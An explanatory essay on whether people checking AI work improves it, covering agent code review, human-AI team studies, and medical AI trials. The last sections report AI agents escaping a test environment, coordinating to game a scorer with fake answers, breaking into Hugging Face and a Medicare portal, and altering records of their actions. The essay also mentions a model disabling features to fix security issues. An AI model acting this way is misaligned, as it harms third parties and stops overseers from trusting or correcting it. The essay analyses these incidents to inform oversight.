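Code that someone has to check can take longer than code they write themselves. Suppose a change would take a programmer T minutes by hand. Getting the code from an agent takes g minutes of the programmer's time and reviewing it takes r. The programmer accepts a share s of the agent's changes and redoes the rest by hand. The average time with the agent is g + r + (1 − s)·T, which is less than T only when:

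s·T > g + r

A programmer might spend 10 minutes requesting a one-hour change from an agent and 30 minutes reviewing the result, however fast the agent writes the code. If the programmer has to redo rejected work by hand, the agent saves time only when more than two-thirds of its work is acceptable. At a 50% acceptance rate, a change takes 70 minutes on average, 17% longer than working by hand. At 80%, it takes 52 minutes.

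In a randomised trial that METR ran from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%. The developers listed tasks they intended to do on their own projects, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The trial covered 246 tasks, according to Domenic, one of the participants.

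The developers in the trial thought AI was making them faster (Bowley, 2026, *METR’s developer productivity research*), although it slowed them down. Their mistake is a good reason to distrust surveys in which programmers estimate how much time AI saves them. But the trial timed whole tasks, so it can't show how much of the extra time was spent checking.

The result is now mainly of historical interest. METR's second trial, from August 2025, covered more than 800 tasks and 57 developers, ten of whom had also taken part in the first. These returning developers were about 18% faster with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 38% faster to 9% slower. Bowley objects to posts that present the 18% as an established productivity gain, because METR considers the data unreliable.

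Some developers refused to take part without AI, and between 30% and 50% of those who did take part held back some tasks they didn't want to do by hand. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made some developers less willing to give up AI for the study. It also became harder to measure how long tasks took, because people worked on something else while an agent ran, or ran several agents at once.

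METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that newer models speed developers up meaningfully, but its trial gives only very weak evidence of how much. Neither this trial nor METR's November pilot separately measured the time people spent checking the AI's code.

### More changes than people can read

Osmani (2026) argues in *Agentic Code Review* that reviewing used to keep pace with programming because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Agents have reversed this. The software host GitHub reported in October 2026 that its users were merging 220 million pull requests a month, three times as many as less than a year before, according to Willison. (A pull request is a proposal to merge a change, usually with a chance for others to review it first.)

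The increase at some AI companies is much larger. Wang (2026), in *How the Claude Code team does code review*, reports that changes to Anthropic's main shared code rose from about 2,500 a day in May to more than 30,000 a day in September. At ten minutes per change, reading 30,000 changes a day would take 625 people working eight-hour days.

Other companies have similar problems on a smaller scale. AAIF, an industry foundation for AI agents, reports that nearly 10,000 pull requests a week move through Datadog, which makes software for monitoring computer systems. Human reviewers there can't catch every change that might cause an outage. Some single changes are too big to read properly. The programmer Jarred Sumner used agents to rewrite Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, in another programming language, and the change added more than a million lines. Willison says Sumner spent most of the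 11 days reading the output of the agents' workflows, looking for problems and adjusting the process. Bun's existing tests could check the new version because they were written in a third language and didn't depend on the old code.

People already merge many agent-written changes without a second person's review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* (2026) examined 230 merged pull requests by agents from 7 May to 5 June, all in public projects that belonged to an organisation or had at least ten stars, GitHub's equivalent of bookmarks. Of these, 44.3% had no human reviewer, though the rate differed greatly between agents.

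| Agent | Had a human reviewer | Median time to merge | Changed any tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 87.5% | 4.3 hours | 35.8% |
| GitHub Copilot | 78.3% | 43 minutes | 28.3% |
| Devin | 41.7% | 17 minutes | 19.2% |
| OpenAI Codex | 38.7% | 11 minutes | 40.8% |
| Jules | 37.5% | 1.2 hours | 17.5% |
| Claude Code | 33.3% | 25 minutes | 42.5% |

Developers may have read some of the 44.3% of changes counted as unreviewed, because Amplifying counts only reviewers other than the author. Some agents work through the developer's own account, so a developer who carefully read the agent's code before proposing it would count as the author, and the change would count as unreviewed. This may also explain part of the difference between agents. The sample is small for a comparison of six products, and it leaves out private code, where most companies do their work.

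Half of the Codex changes were merged within 11 minutes, which is enough time to read a small fix but not a large feature. For every agent, most merged changes didn't change any tests. That is fine when existing tests cover the change, but a new discount rule would have no automatic check without a new test.

### What AI reviewers catch

Other AI agents can review code when there is too much for people to read. Anthropic began selling such a reviewer in March 2026. Its *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes how several agents look for bugs in parallel, try to verify their findings to filter out false alarms, and rank the remaining bugs by severity. An average review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. At $20 each, a hundred reviews cost $2,000, so they are worth the price if they prevent more than one $2,000 bug, not counting the time engineers spend on the reviewer's comments.

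Anthropic reports that the share of its own pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. Reviews found problems in 84% of changes of more than 1,000 lines and in 31% of those under 50 lines. One single-line change looked routine but would have stopped users from logging in to a service. The engineer who wrote it said they wouldn't have noticed the problem.

Engineers marked fewer than 1% of the findings as incorrect, which suggests that false alarms are rare, although some engineers may ignore a bad comment instead of marking it. These figures don't measure how many bugs the reviewer missed. Estimating that would require planting known bugs or waiting for missed ones to cause trouble. According to paddo, the Claude Code team does something like the latter. It turns every past incident into a test for the reviewer and keeps a change to the reviewer only if the score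 improves.

The main weakness of this arrangement is that the same model may write and review the code, so the reviews may all miss the same bugs. Suppose one review catches 70% of bugs. If each review's misses were independent, three reviews would catch 97%. But suppose the model never detects 20% of bugs and each review catches 87.5% of the others, which is still 70% of the total. Three reviews would then catch just under 80%, and more reviews could not raise the total above 80%.

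A second model can help if it catches bugs that the first one misses. After Claude has reviewed a change, paddo runs another company's model to review it again. Five weeks of logs included 51 of these second reviews. In 45 of them, the second model found at least one bug that Claude then confirmed, and in 29 it found a serious one. Codex and Grok, for instance, separately found that a refund could count twice after the payment service failed to respond in time.

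These numbers are only a rough guide. The 51 reviews covered about ten changes with serious bugs, and one change accounts for 12 of the 29 serious results. Some of the code changed between the two reviews, so a few bugs may have been new. The results also weren't compared with a second review by Claude, which might have found some of the same bugs. paddo's repeated trials on real past changes are better evidence of shared blind spots. Anthropic's Opus model failed the same two tests in all four attempts at one change, while Gemini 4 Argon passed them every time. On another change, every model from every company failed, so using a second company's model doesn't remove all shared errors.

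About a quarter of the second model's findings were wrong, and someone or something has to reject those before an agent changes code that was already right. Reviewers can also keep finding things to improve indefinitely. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) describes one pull request that went through more than 50 rounds of AI review in a night. According to paddo, the team now stops after three rounds and has the author rethink the change. When Anthropic's engineers built a new system for storing code, they also had to steer Claude away from complicating parts of it to guard against hypothetical dangers.

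A second model can also approve or block an agent's actions while it works, before there is any finished code to review.

### Shipping without human review

Some teams have stopped reading the code. StrongDM, which makes software for controlling access to computer systems, described its "software factory" in February 2026. People provide specifications and scenarios, which describe how someone would use the software and what should happen. Agents write the code, run it against the scenarios and revise it until it behaves as required. The rules forbid humans to review the code. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software*, wondered how this could be sensible when language models are so prone to mistakes a person wouldn't make.

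Scenarios test the whole program from the user's side, so they can catch errors that narrower tests miss. A scenario for the shop might have a customer fill a basket to exactly £100 and expect to pay £90. Scenarios work best when the agents writing the code can't see them all, for the same reason MirrorCode hides a third of its tests. But someone still has to think of the cases to test, such as a basket of exactly £100.

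Willison's post of 29 October describes a more extreme case, Spawn, an online game in which players change the game world by typing requests. Its agents edit the live code and release a new version every hour, and the company treats an hour without a release as the most serious kind of incident. About 60% of the work starts from a production error, a bug report by the game's own AI, a feature request or something odd in the logs. The company can undo a broken change in 30 seconds, and it breaks things on purpose to test its recovery. It spends over $3 million a month on running the models, which it says is 30 times its payroll. That implies a payroll of about $100,000 a month, which would pay for far too few people to read everything the agents write.

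Being able to reverse a change quickly limits the damage only once someone notices a problem. Suppose 50 customers a day place orders of exactly £100 at the shop with the faulty discount. If the shop finds and reverses the error within an hour, it overcharges about two of them, or £20 in total. But the faulty code doesn't crash or trigger an alarm. If nobody notices for 30 days, the shop overcharges 1,500 customers a total of £15,000. Releasing the change to 1% of customers first would reduce that to £150, but it might take longer for anyone to complain because fewer people would be affected. Reversing a change also can't recover private data that has already leaked.

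Spawn also had a failure that any player would have noticed. The company had GPT-6 Astra fix the problems from a security review, and everything stopped working because the model had secured the insecure features by turning them off. Willison thinks Spawn's approach works surprisingly well for the company, but he has trouble imagining it for software where mistakes have worse consequences.

Little is public about how many bugs such teams release. Willison's account of Spawn includes no defect rate, and StrongDM's rule against human review isn't evidence of how well its software works. OpenAI's advertising product for ChatGPT also has no human-written code, according to InfoQ's *QCon San Francisco 2026* (2026), but its engineers still reviewed pull requests in batches. They reported problems including sloppy code and unsafe actions by agents.

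The Claude Code team has published better figures. Agents write about 90% of its code, and its changes go through tests, AI review and a separate security review. A program then estimates the risk of each change and, based on that, requires zero, one or two people to approve it. Anthropic's staff use new features before customers do, and the team can switch them off quickly. Between June and September 2026, the number of merged changes more than doubled, while the share the team later had to reverse fell by more than 40%.

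That is encouraging, but the number of reversed changes may still have risen. If merges exactly doubled and the share reversed fell by exactly 40%, the team reversed 20% more changes than before. Wang doesn't give the share, and it isn't the same as a defect rate, because nobody reverses a change whose bug they haven't noticed. The models also improved during those months, which may explain some of the drop. And people still approve the riskiest changes, including those to billing, so the figures don't show how the team would do without any human review.

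The strongest evidence that testing can replace reading code predates language models. Luu worked until 2013 at Centaur, a processor design company that didn't review code by default. Instead, about 1,000 computers constantly generated and ran tests, mostly random ones, for roughly 20 designers and 20 test engineers. The company permanently kept every test that exposed a bug, and the full collection eventually took three months to run. Luu says Centaur shipped fewer than one significant user-visible bug a year, far fewer than any software company Luu has worked for.

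Luu estimates that Centaur spent about 55% of its effort on testing, and its test engineers were specialists. The designs were also written by people, who may have made different mistakes from those an agent would make. Processors arguably have an unusually exact definition of correct behaviour too, but Luu says the same method has since worked on every kind of software that someone said it couldn't work for.

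Agents make this kind of testing much less work, but they don't yet do it well without direction. Luu finds that a random tester written by a language model usually turns up real bugs within minutes but misses basic cases that a person would cover even in a hurry. Luu has also tried having agents improve software quality in a loop by themselves, but no attempt has worked well enough without outside feedback, such as occasional human input or user reports. According to AAIF, the company HumanLayer similarly argues that software factories with no human review will need much better automatic checks.

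Teams with older software find it harder to give up code review. Cate (2026), in *Attempting to reverse engineer code review*, compares their situation to self-driving cars sharing the road with human drivers. People and agents change the same code, and much of what the program has to do may not be written in any specification. A new product can have scenarios from the first day, while a ten-year-old billing system may depend on rules that only a few employees remember.

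Reviewing code also teaches people how the program works, which tests don't do. A Place for Mom, a company that helps families find care for older relatives, has built a system with agents from the start and merged 2,822 pull requests in ten months. Austin Brown, one of its engineers, says this creates "comprehension debt", because an engineer can release in two hours what used to take two days but may not understand it well enough to repair it at two in the morning. Anthropic's team says nobody needs to remember how all of Claude Code works, since engineers can have Claude explain the part they are working on. That will often be enough, but Claude's explanation is least dependable when Claude wrote the fault and then missed it in review.

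## Does a human checker improve what the machine produces?

On average, a person and an AI system together do worse than the better of the two alone. In experiments where the person was better at the task, the pair usually did better than either alone, but where the AI was better, adding the person usually made the results worse.

The main evidence is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis that pools the results of 106 experiments from January 2020 to June 2023. The experiments come from 74 of the 5,126 papers searched, and each measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. Many had several conditions or measures, so the analysis covers 370 effect sizes, or measured differences.

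Some experiments scored accuracy and others scored errors or quality. To put them on one scale, the researchers used Hedges' g:

g = J × (M₁ − M₂) / s

M₁ is the pair's average score, M₂ is the average score it is compared with, and s is the standard deviation, which measures how much scores vary within the groups. J, which corrects for the tendency of small samples to exaggerate differences, is about 0.98 for an experiment with 40 people and closer to 1 for larger ones. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, a g of −0.23 means the pair scored about 2.3 points lower.

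| Comparison | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Pair against the human alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Pair against the better of the two | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, for decisions between fixed options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The same, for creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The same, where the human was better alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
| The same, where the AI was better alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

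People can easily misjudge a human–AI team. For example, a hospital that only compares how its doctors perform with and without an AI tool will see the gain in the first row but miss the loss in the second. Vaccaro said in MIT Sloan's *When humans and AI work best together* that organisations tend to overestimate how well their existing arrangements work.

The result for creative tasks is less certain, because it is based on only 34 effect sizes and the interval includes zero. The pairs did significantly better on these tasks than on decisions, but they may not have beaten the better partner working alone.

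### Fake reviews and birds

Two tasks from one study illustrate the pattern. Participants for both tasks came from the same pool and saw the AI's prediction before deciding. The AI was right 73% of the time on each task.

On one task, people telling fake hotel reviews from real ones were right 55% of the time alone, barely better than chance. With the AI they were right 69% of the time, less often than if they had accepted its every prediction. On the other task, identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI.

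The potential gain from working together was about the same for the reviews and the birds. If the human's and the AI's mistakes were unrelated, someone who always knew which of them to believe would have scored 88% on the reviews and 95% on the birds, both about 15 points above the better partner's score. The bird-watchers achieved most of that gain, while the people judging reviews scored four points below the better partner.

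Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at recognising when the AI is wrong. That fits both results, although the experiments didn't test it directly. It also matches the rule from centaur chess that a person helps only if they are right in more than half of all disagreements with the machine. On the reviews, if the person's mistakes and the AI's were unrelated, the AI would be right in about 69% of disagreements. Someone who overruled it without a good way of choosing when to do so would usually make the result worse.

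These averages are a poor guide to any particular job, because results varied greatly between experiments. Most of the measures also counted every error equally. A radiologist who gets a few easy cases wrong but catches one cancer the AI missed may lower average accuracy and still be worth having. In more than 95% of the arrangements, the human received the AI's input and made the final decision, so the analysis provides little evidence about other ways of dividing the work.

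### Newer experiments with language models

The experiments in the 2024 analysis ended before most people had used a language model at work. Although the experiments showed a loss on average, *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that those from 2022 and 2023 alone showed no overall loss or gain.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis for generative AI with almost entirely new studies and again found a loss. By late October 2026 it covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35, 95% interval −0.52 to −0.18). Without eight outlying experiments, the loss shrinks to g = −0.20.

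Only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes come from experiments that tested the AI alone. The other 91% can show whether AI helps people, but not whether adding a person improves on the AI's own results. This is a strange gap in such a large literature, since a firm needs to know that when deciding whether to keep its reviewers.

AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the numbers. The researchers checked samples of 30 papers at each step, which is enough to find frequent mistakes but not rare ones. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed papers, so many of the models studied are probably much weaker than those of late 2026. Better models will more often outperform the people checking them. If the pattern from 2024 holds, human checking will then make results worse on more kinds of task, but nobody has run enough experiments with the newest models to know.

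### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is the best-known reason why checkers fail. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate breast X-rays with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82% to 46%.

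Those radiologists could read most of the images correctly, but a wrong suggestion led many of them to answer incorrectly. Experience helped a lot, but even experts got more than half of the images wrong when the suggestion was wrong. A firm that tests how well its checkers do the task without the machine will therefore overestimate how many of the machine's errors they will catch.

Checkers can also make the opposite mistake and overrule a machine that is usually right, perhaps because they dislike automation. Telling people to be more sceptical will help them catch more of the machine's errors but also lead them to overrule more of its correct answers, unless they can tell which answers deserve scepticism. Neither explanations nor confidence levels, which could help them judge this, made a significant difference in the 2024 analysis. In the 2026 analysis, people gained more from AI that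 explained its answers, but Vaccaro and colleagues tested many such factors without correcting for the number of comparisons.

A third problem is that careful checking becomes harder to reward as machines improve. Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argues in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that workers reasonably put in less effort when they expect to find nothing. If a careful check costs a worker $5 worth of effort and catches 60% of errors, a bonus for each error found makes the effort worthwhile only if it is at least $83 when the machine errs in 10% of cases, $833 when it errs in 1% and $8,333 when it errs in 0.1%. Few employers pay that much, so checkers may catch a smaller share of errors as the machine improves and the remaining errors become harder to find.

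### Counting the same evidence twice

Even a careful checker who trusts the machine to the right degree can misuse its answer. Suppose a patient is equally likely to have a disease or not, so the odds are 1 to 1. A doctor sees a shadow on the X-ray and judges that it raises the odds of disease to 4 to 1. An AI also reports odds of 4 to 1, based on the same shadow.

If the two readings were independent evidence, the doctor should multiply their odds, giving 4 × 4 = 16 to 1, or a probability of about 94%. But both readings come from the same shadow. If the AI detected nothing in it that the doctor had missed, its agreement adds no information and the odds are still 4 to 1, or 80%. A doctor who multiplied the odds anyway, and who operates only when at least 90% sure, would operate on this patient by mistake.

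In practice, the AI's reading would have some value because it could reassure a doctor who might have misread the shadow. The correct figure would then be between 80% and 94%, depending on how often the doctor and the AI make the same mistakes.

*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of this double counting in an experiment with 227 professional radiologists. They diagnosed past patients from their chest X-rays, sometimes with an AI's predictions and sometimes with the patient's clinical history, such as symptoms and laboratory results. The AI saw only the X-ray. The researchers took the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

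The AI alone was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions didn't improve the radiologists' average accuracy, even though it moved their estimates 18% closer to the AI's. The predictions improved accuracy when the AI was confident that a patient didn't have the condition and reduced it when the AI was uncertain, and these effects cancelled out. About 48% of the radiologists improved on average.

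The researchers then estimated how much weight the radiologists gave to each source. In the model that fitted best, radiologists treated the AI's reading as independent of their own, but also gave it far too little weight:

final odds = (own odds)^0.88 × (AI's evidence)^0.26

Someone who gave each source its full weight would have both exponents equal to 1. In the shadow example, this formula gives odds of 4.9 to 1, or 83%. The correct answer is 80%, because the AI has nothing to add. Doctors are only slightly overconfident here because their two errors nearly cancel. If the AI's evidence were independent, the correct answer would be 94%, but doctors with the same habits would still say 83%, which is far too cautious.

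Double counting also explains why an unsure AI can do harm. Suppose one patient in ten has a condition, and a faint shadow leads both the doctor and the AI to put the probability at 30%. The AI's estimate is above the usual 10%, so the doctor takes it as further evidence of disease. By the formula, the doctor would raise the estimate to about 40%, although the shadow supports only 30%. Underweighting alone wouldn't cause this, because a doctor who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the right answer.

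The experiment used an image classifier from 2019, which is much simpler than current language models. A doctor can question a language model about its reasoning, which might reveal that it relied on the same shadow. But this kind of mistake can happen with any type of AI. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) warns that a researcher and an AI may agree because both learned from the same papers, so their agreement doesn't confirm that the papers are right.

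### Doctors who use language models

In a 2024 trial, *Large language model influence on diagnostic reasoning*, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through written cases with either GPT-4 and their usual reference materials or the reference materials alone. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

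Some of the difference between GPT-4 alone and the doctors using it came from how well people used the tool. The researchers had written a careful prompt for the model's own attempt, while the doctors asked it whatever they liked and had no special training. The result therefore doesn't show that the doctors were given equally good answers and made them worse.

A second trial by the same group, in 2025, was more favourable. It tested 92 doctors on treatment decisions, where there is often no single right answer. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher than those without it, and took about two minutes longer per case. The doctors with GPT-4 did about as well as GPT-4 alone, so there was no sign that they improved on the model's answers.

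Also in 2025, OpenAI and the Kenyan company Penda Health tested a language model as the checker at 15 clinics in Nairobi. It read clinicians' notes during visits and warned them of possible mistakes, but the clinicians still made all the decisions. Over nearly 40,000 visits by real patients, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it, according to doctors who reviewed the records. This is good evidence for having machines check people's work, but the study can't show whether people should check the work of machines.

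Since then, the machines have moved further ahead on difficult written cases. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (October 2026) announced a study, published in *Science*, of MAI-DxO, a system that uses language models as a panel of doctors who question the patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. The cases were simulated, and both the system and the human doctors received only the information they requested.

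On 304 very hard cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, the system was right 83% of the time. General physicians were right 36% of the time with reference materials and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to doctors. As TechCrunch pointed out, hospitals would normally give such difficult cases to specialists or teams, and the study tested neither. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the simulation also didn't establish whether patients would do better. Microsoft has begun working with a Boston hospital on a study of real patients.

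The figures suggest that a doctor would find it hard to improve the system's diagnoses by checking them, though they can't show what would happen in practice. If the doctors' and the system's mistakes on the hardest cases were unrelated, only the doctor would be right in about 6% of those cases and only the system in about 53%. A checker who always knew which to believe could raise the score from 83% to 89%. But wrongly overruling the system in one in eight of the cases that only it got right would cancel the entire gain.

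### Replacing one of two readers

The strongest evidence from real patients comes from breast cancer screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women to this standard method or screening with AI. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read mammograms with scores up to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

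The radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found more cancers, 338 compared with 262. They recalled slightly more healthy women, about 1.5% compared with 1.4%.

Finding more cancers isn't always better, because some would never have harmed the patient. The researchers therefore also counted interval cancers, which appear after a clear result and before the next screening. The results, published in The Lancet in January 2026, showed 82 in the AI group and 93 in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, but the trial was designed to show only that the new method was no worse, and it did.

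MASAI shows that screening programmes can safely remove one of two human readers from most cases if software helps the other. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial didn't test removing both readers.

| Study | Cases | Did it test the AI alone? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2024 | Written | Yes | AI alone did better than doctors using it |
| Goh and colleagues, 2025 | Written | Yes | Doctors using AI did about as well as AI alone |
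| Agarwal and colleagues | Past patients' X-rays | Yes | AI alone beat most radiologists, and its predictions didn't help them on average |
| Penda Health and OpenAI | Real patients | No | Clinicians made fewer errors with AI |
| Microsoft AI | Simulated | Yes, but not doctors using it | AI did much better than general physicians |
| MASAI | Real patients | No | More cancers found with fewer readings |

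Neither trial with real patients tested the AI alone, understandably, since few hospitals would leave patients' care to an untested system. The evidence against human checking therefore comes from written cases and old images, where doctors can't examine the patient and mistakes harm nobody. Doctors might check more carefully when a real patient's health depends on it, or less carefully because they are busier.

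### When a checker does help

A human checker is most likely to help when they know something the machine doesn't. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, seeing the clinical history improved radiologists' accuracy, while seeing the AI's predictions didn't. A persistent cough, for example, makes pneumonia a more likely cause of a shadow on an X-ray, and the AI couldn't know about the cough. If the shadow supports disease by 4 to 1 and the history separately supports it by 4 to 1, the doctor is right to multiply the two and get 16 to 1, or a 94% chance of disease.

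This suggests choosing an AI for what it adds to the person's knowledge as well as for its accuracy. Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, told Wharton Human AI Research that a slightly weaker AI can be more useful to a person if it uses information the person hasn't seen. The person's own advantage may not last, though. If a hospital gives a language model the patient's records too, the doctor's remaining advantage is whatever nobody wrote down, such as how ill the patient looks.

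A checker who is no better than the machine overall can also improve its output, if they are better at one kind of case and can recognise it. The amateur Go player who knows about the ring trap is an extreme example. Cachon considers recognising which tasks AI handles reliably a separate skill from reviewing or fixing its work.

Checking can also be a different skill from doing. Someone who could never find the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture can still verify it with a calculation. Most of the decisions in the 2024 analysis weren't like this. Checking whether a hotel review is fake means judging the review, which is the original task again. The pattern that weaker people make stronger machines worse therefore probably applies much less to work that is easier to check than to do. A code reviewer who can run the program has a better chance of catching mistakes than one who only reads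 it.

If the person and the machine are good at different parts of a job, they could divide it accordingly. Three experiments in the 2024 analysis tried this, and their average result was positive (g = 0.22) but far too uncertain to be conclusive. In the 2026 analysis, pairs that divided the work did better, both against people alone and against the better partner. This is encouraging, but the studies that divided the work may also have differed in other ways. According to Radiology Business' *Noted scientists urge imaging groups to consider ‘division of labor’*, the cardiologist Eric Topol and Pranav Rajpurkar, another of the researchers behind the radiology experiment, recommend this approach for radiology.

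Work can also be divided by case, with people reviewing only the cases where the machine is unsure. Agarwal and colleagues used their results to calculate who should look for one common type of shadow on each X-ray: the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. If missing a diagnosis costs less than about $100, the AI should decide nearly every case. However high that cost is, radiologists should read no more than about half the cases, mostly without seeing the prediction. The most accurate arrangement would save $4.90 a case compared with having a radiologist read every case at about $10 each, and it would make fewer costly errors.

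Withholding the AI's prediction from the radiologist prevents double counting in the cases where the AI can help least. This is the best solution only for people who combine evidence as badly as these radiologists did. If training could teach them to combine it correctly, many more cases should go to a radiologist with the AI's help.

Selective review depends on the machine being less confident when it is wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) tested this by pairing people with AIs that were all right 66% of the time but differed in how likely they were to be more confident in a right answer than in a wrong one. For every 10-point increase in that likelihood, the pair's accuracy improved by about 2 points relative to the better partner alone.

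A firm that plans to review only the cases a system flags as uncertain may be better off with a slightly less accurate system if its warnings are more reliable. The firm would also need to check a random sample of the accepted cases, as in Utah's plan for prescription renewals, to find mistakes the system did not flag.

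## Are there reasons for oversight where the machine performs better?

Yes, there are at least four reasons. A machine with better average results can still make a rare, disastrous mistake. It can also score well by doing something its user doesn't want. When it harms someone, a person or an organisation has to put things right. And people who hand a job to a machine may lose the skill to do it themselves. These problems don't mean that a person should approve every decision, which is often a poor way to address them.

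### Rare and expensive failures

Suppose mistakes by a firm's staff cost it $10 per case on average, and everyday mistakes by the machine that could replace them cost $2.50. But once in a million cases, the machine makes a mistake that costs $20 million. That adds $20 to its average, so its mistakes cost more than twice as much as the staff's. A trial of 10,000 cases would have only about a 1% chance of revealing this failure. By the formula for error-free cases given earlier, the firm would need about three million cases without a disaster to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in a million.

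Copies of one model can also fail together. If 1,000 small firms each have their own bookkeeper, and each bookkeeper has a 1% chance of misreading a new tax rule, about ten firms will file a wrong return, and there is almost no chance that more than 30 will. If all the firms instead use the same model, which also has a 1% chance of misreading the rule, the average is still ten wrong returns, but there is a 1% chance that all 1,000 returns are wrong. A thousand wrong returns at once could overwhelm accountants who can correct ten in an ordinary week.

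In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking problems got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators from the research firms METR and Redwood Research found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged 70,000 messages on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack, which obtained data from Hugging Face (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*).

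The main attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to find out whether the intruders had affected OpenAI's own data. OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

People took much longer to learn of an earlier incident in Australia, described in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). On 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI had identified the incident by 12 August, when it was reviewing billions of past runs. It told the responsible agency, Services Australia, on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. The message went to an inbox for tips from the public, where staff first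 saw it almost 36 hours later.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or other personal information, so the direct harm was probably small. The prime minister still complained that disclosure had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). OpenAI later named four Australian agencies that its models had accessed in June (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), the company apologised and admitted that it should have responded better.

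The agents in both incidents ran inside OpenAI without the usual safeguards of its public products, so the incidents can't show how often a released product would do the same. They do show that a serious failure can escape notice for weeks, even at the company that built the system. Ordinary tests would also miss the unusual conditions of the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI found that its agents behaved worst when they had tasks that might be impossible and a very large budget for working on them. The hardest 22% of the tasks made up 93% of those the agents discussed on their message board. A test with only solvable tasks might have made the same agents look harmless.

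People also cause rare disasters, and a fair comparison has to count them. In 1995 one trader, Nick Leeson, ruined the British bank Barings with losses of £827 million, which he had hidden for more than two years. A firm that rejects a machine because it might cause a one-in-a-million catastrophe, without considering what its own staff might do, may end up with the greater risk.

A person also couldn't have prevented the Hugging Face attack by reading everything. At half a minute per message, the 70,000 messages alone would take one reader about 73 working days. This is a strong argument against having people approve each step, but a weaker one against oversight in general. At Barings, Leeson both made the trades and ran the office that recorded them. Giving the record-keeping to someone else would have made the losses much harder to hide, without anyone having to approve every trade.

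### Good results for the wrong reason

A company might use an agent to answer complaints and judge it by customers' ratings. Suppose one version of the agent has learned to solve people's problems and another has learned to get good ratings. Both try to find a late parcel, because finding it solves the problem and earns a good rating. But when a customer is wrong about what a guarantee covers, the second version may agree with them and get five stars. It could then have better ratings than the first version, even though it has left the company with a promise it can't keep.

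"Aim" here means only the outcome that a system's behaviour tends to bring about, and it implies nothing about consciousness or feelings. The problem is one of evidence. By Bayes' rule, test results change the odds between two explanations like this:

new odds = old odds × (chance of these results if the aim is right) / (chance of these results if it is wrong)

If both agents would behave identically in every test, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change, however many tests the company runs. The company needs situations in which the two aims lead to different behaviour, and it may not know which situations those are.

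The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a score rather than the purpose behind it. According to METR and Redwood Research, within hours of finding one another they had found a way to produce the answers to the hacking problems without solving them as intended. After that, they spent nearly all their effort trying to make the answers look genuine to the automatic scorer, so a perfect score would have been a sign that the deception had worked. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and they also altered records of their own actions.

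Employers can't see their employees' aims either, and usually judge them by their work. A sceptic could add that gaming a test is an ordinary training fault, which developers can find and fix. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has observed, and its newest model cheated in fewer than 1% of runs in Gray Swan's tests. If a system does well in enough different situations, its aims may not matter.

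This argument is convincing where the check covers everything that matters. If the model can't tamper with the check, a proof that passes Lean is correct whether the model was aiming for truth or a high score. The argument is much less convincing for an agent that can send messages, spend money or reach other computers, because it may do harm that the score doesn't measure. An employee who only wants to look good also has colleagues with other motives, who may notice and object, but an AI agent's colleagues may be copies of it. At Hugging Face, hundreds of them joined in.

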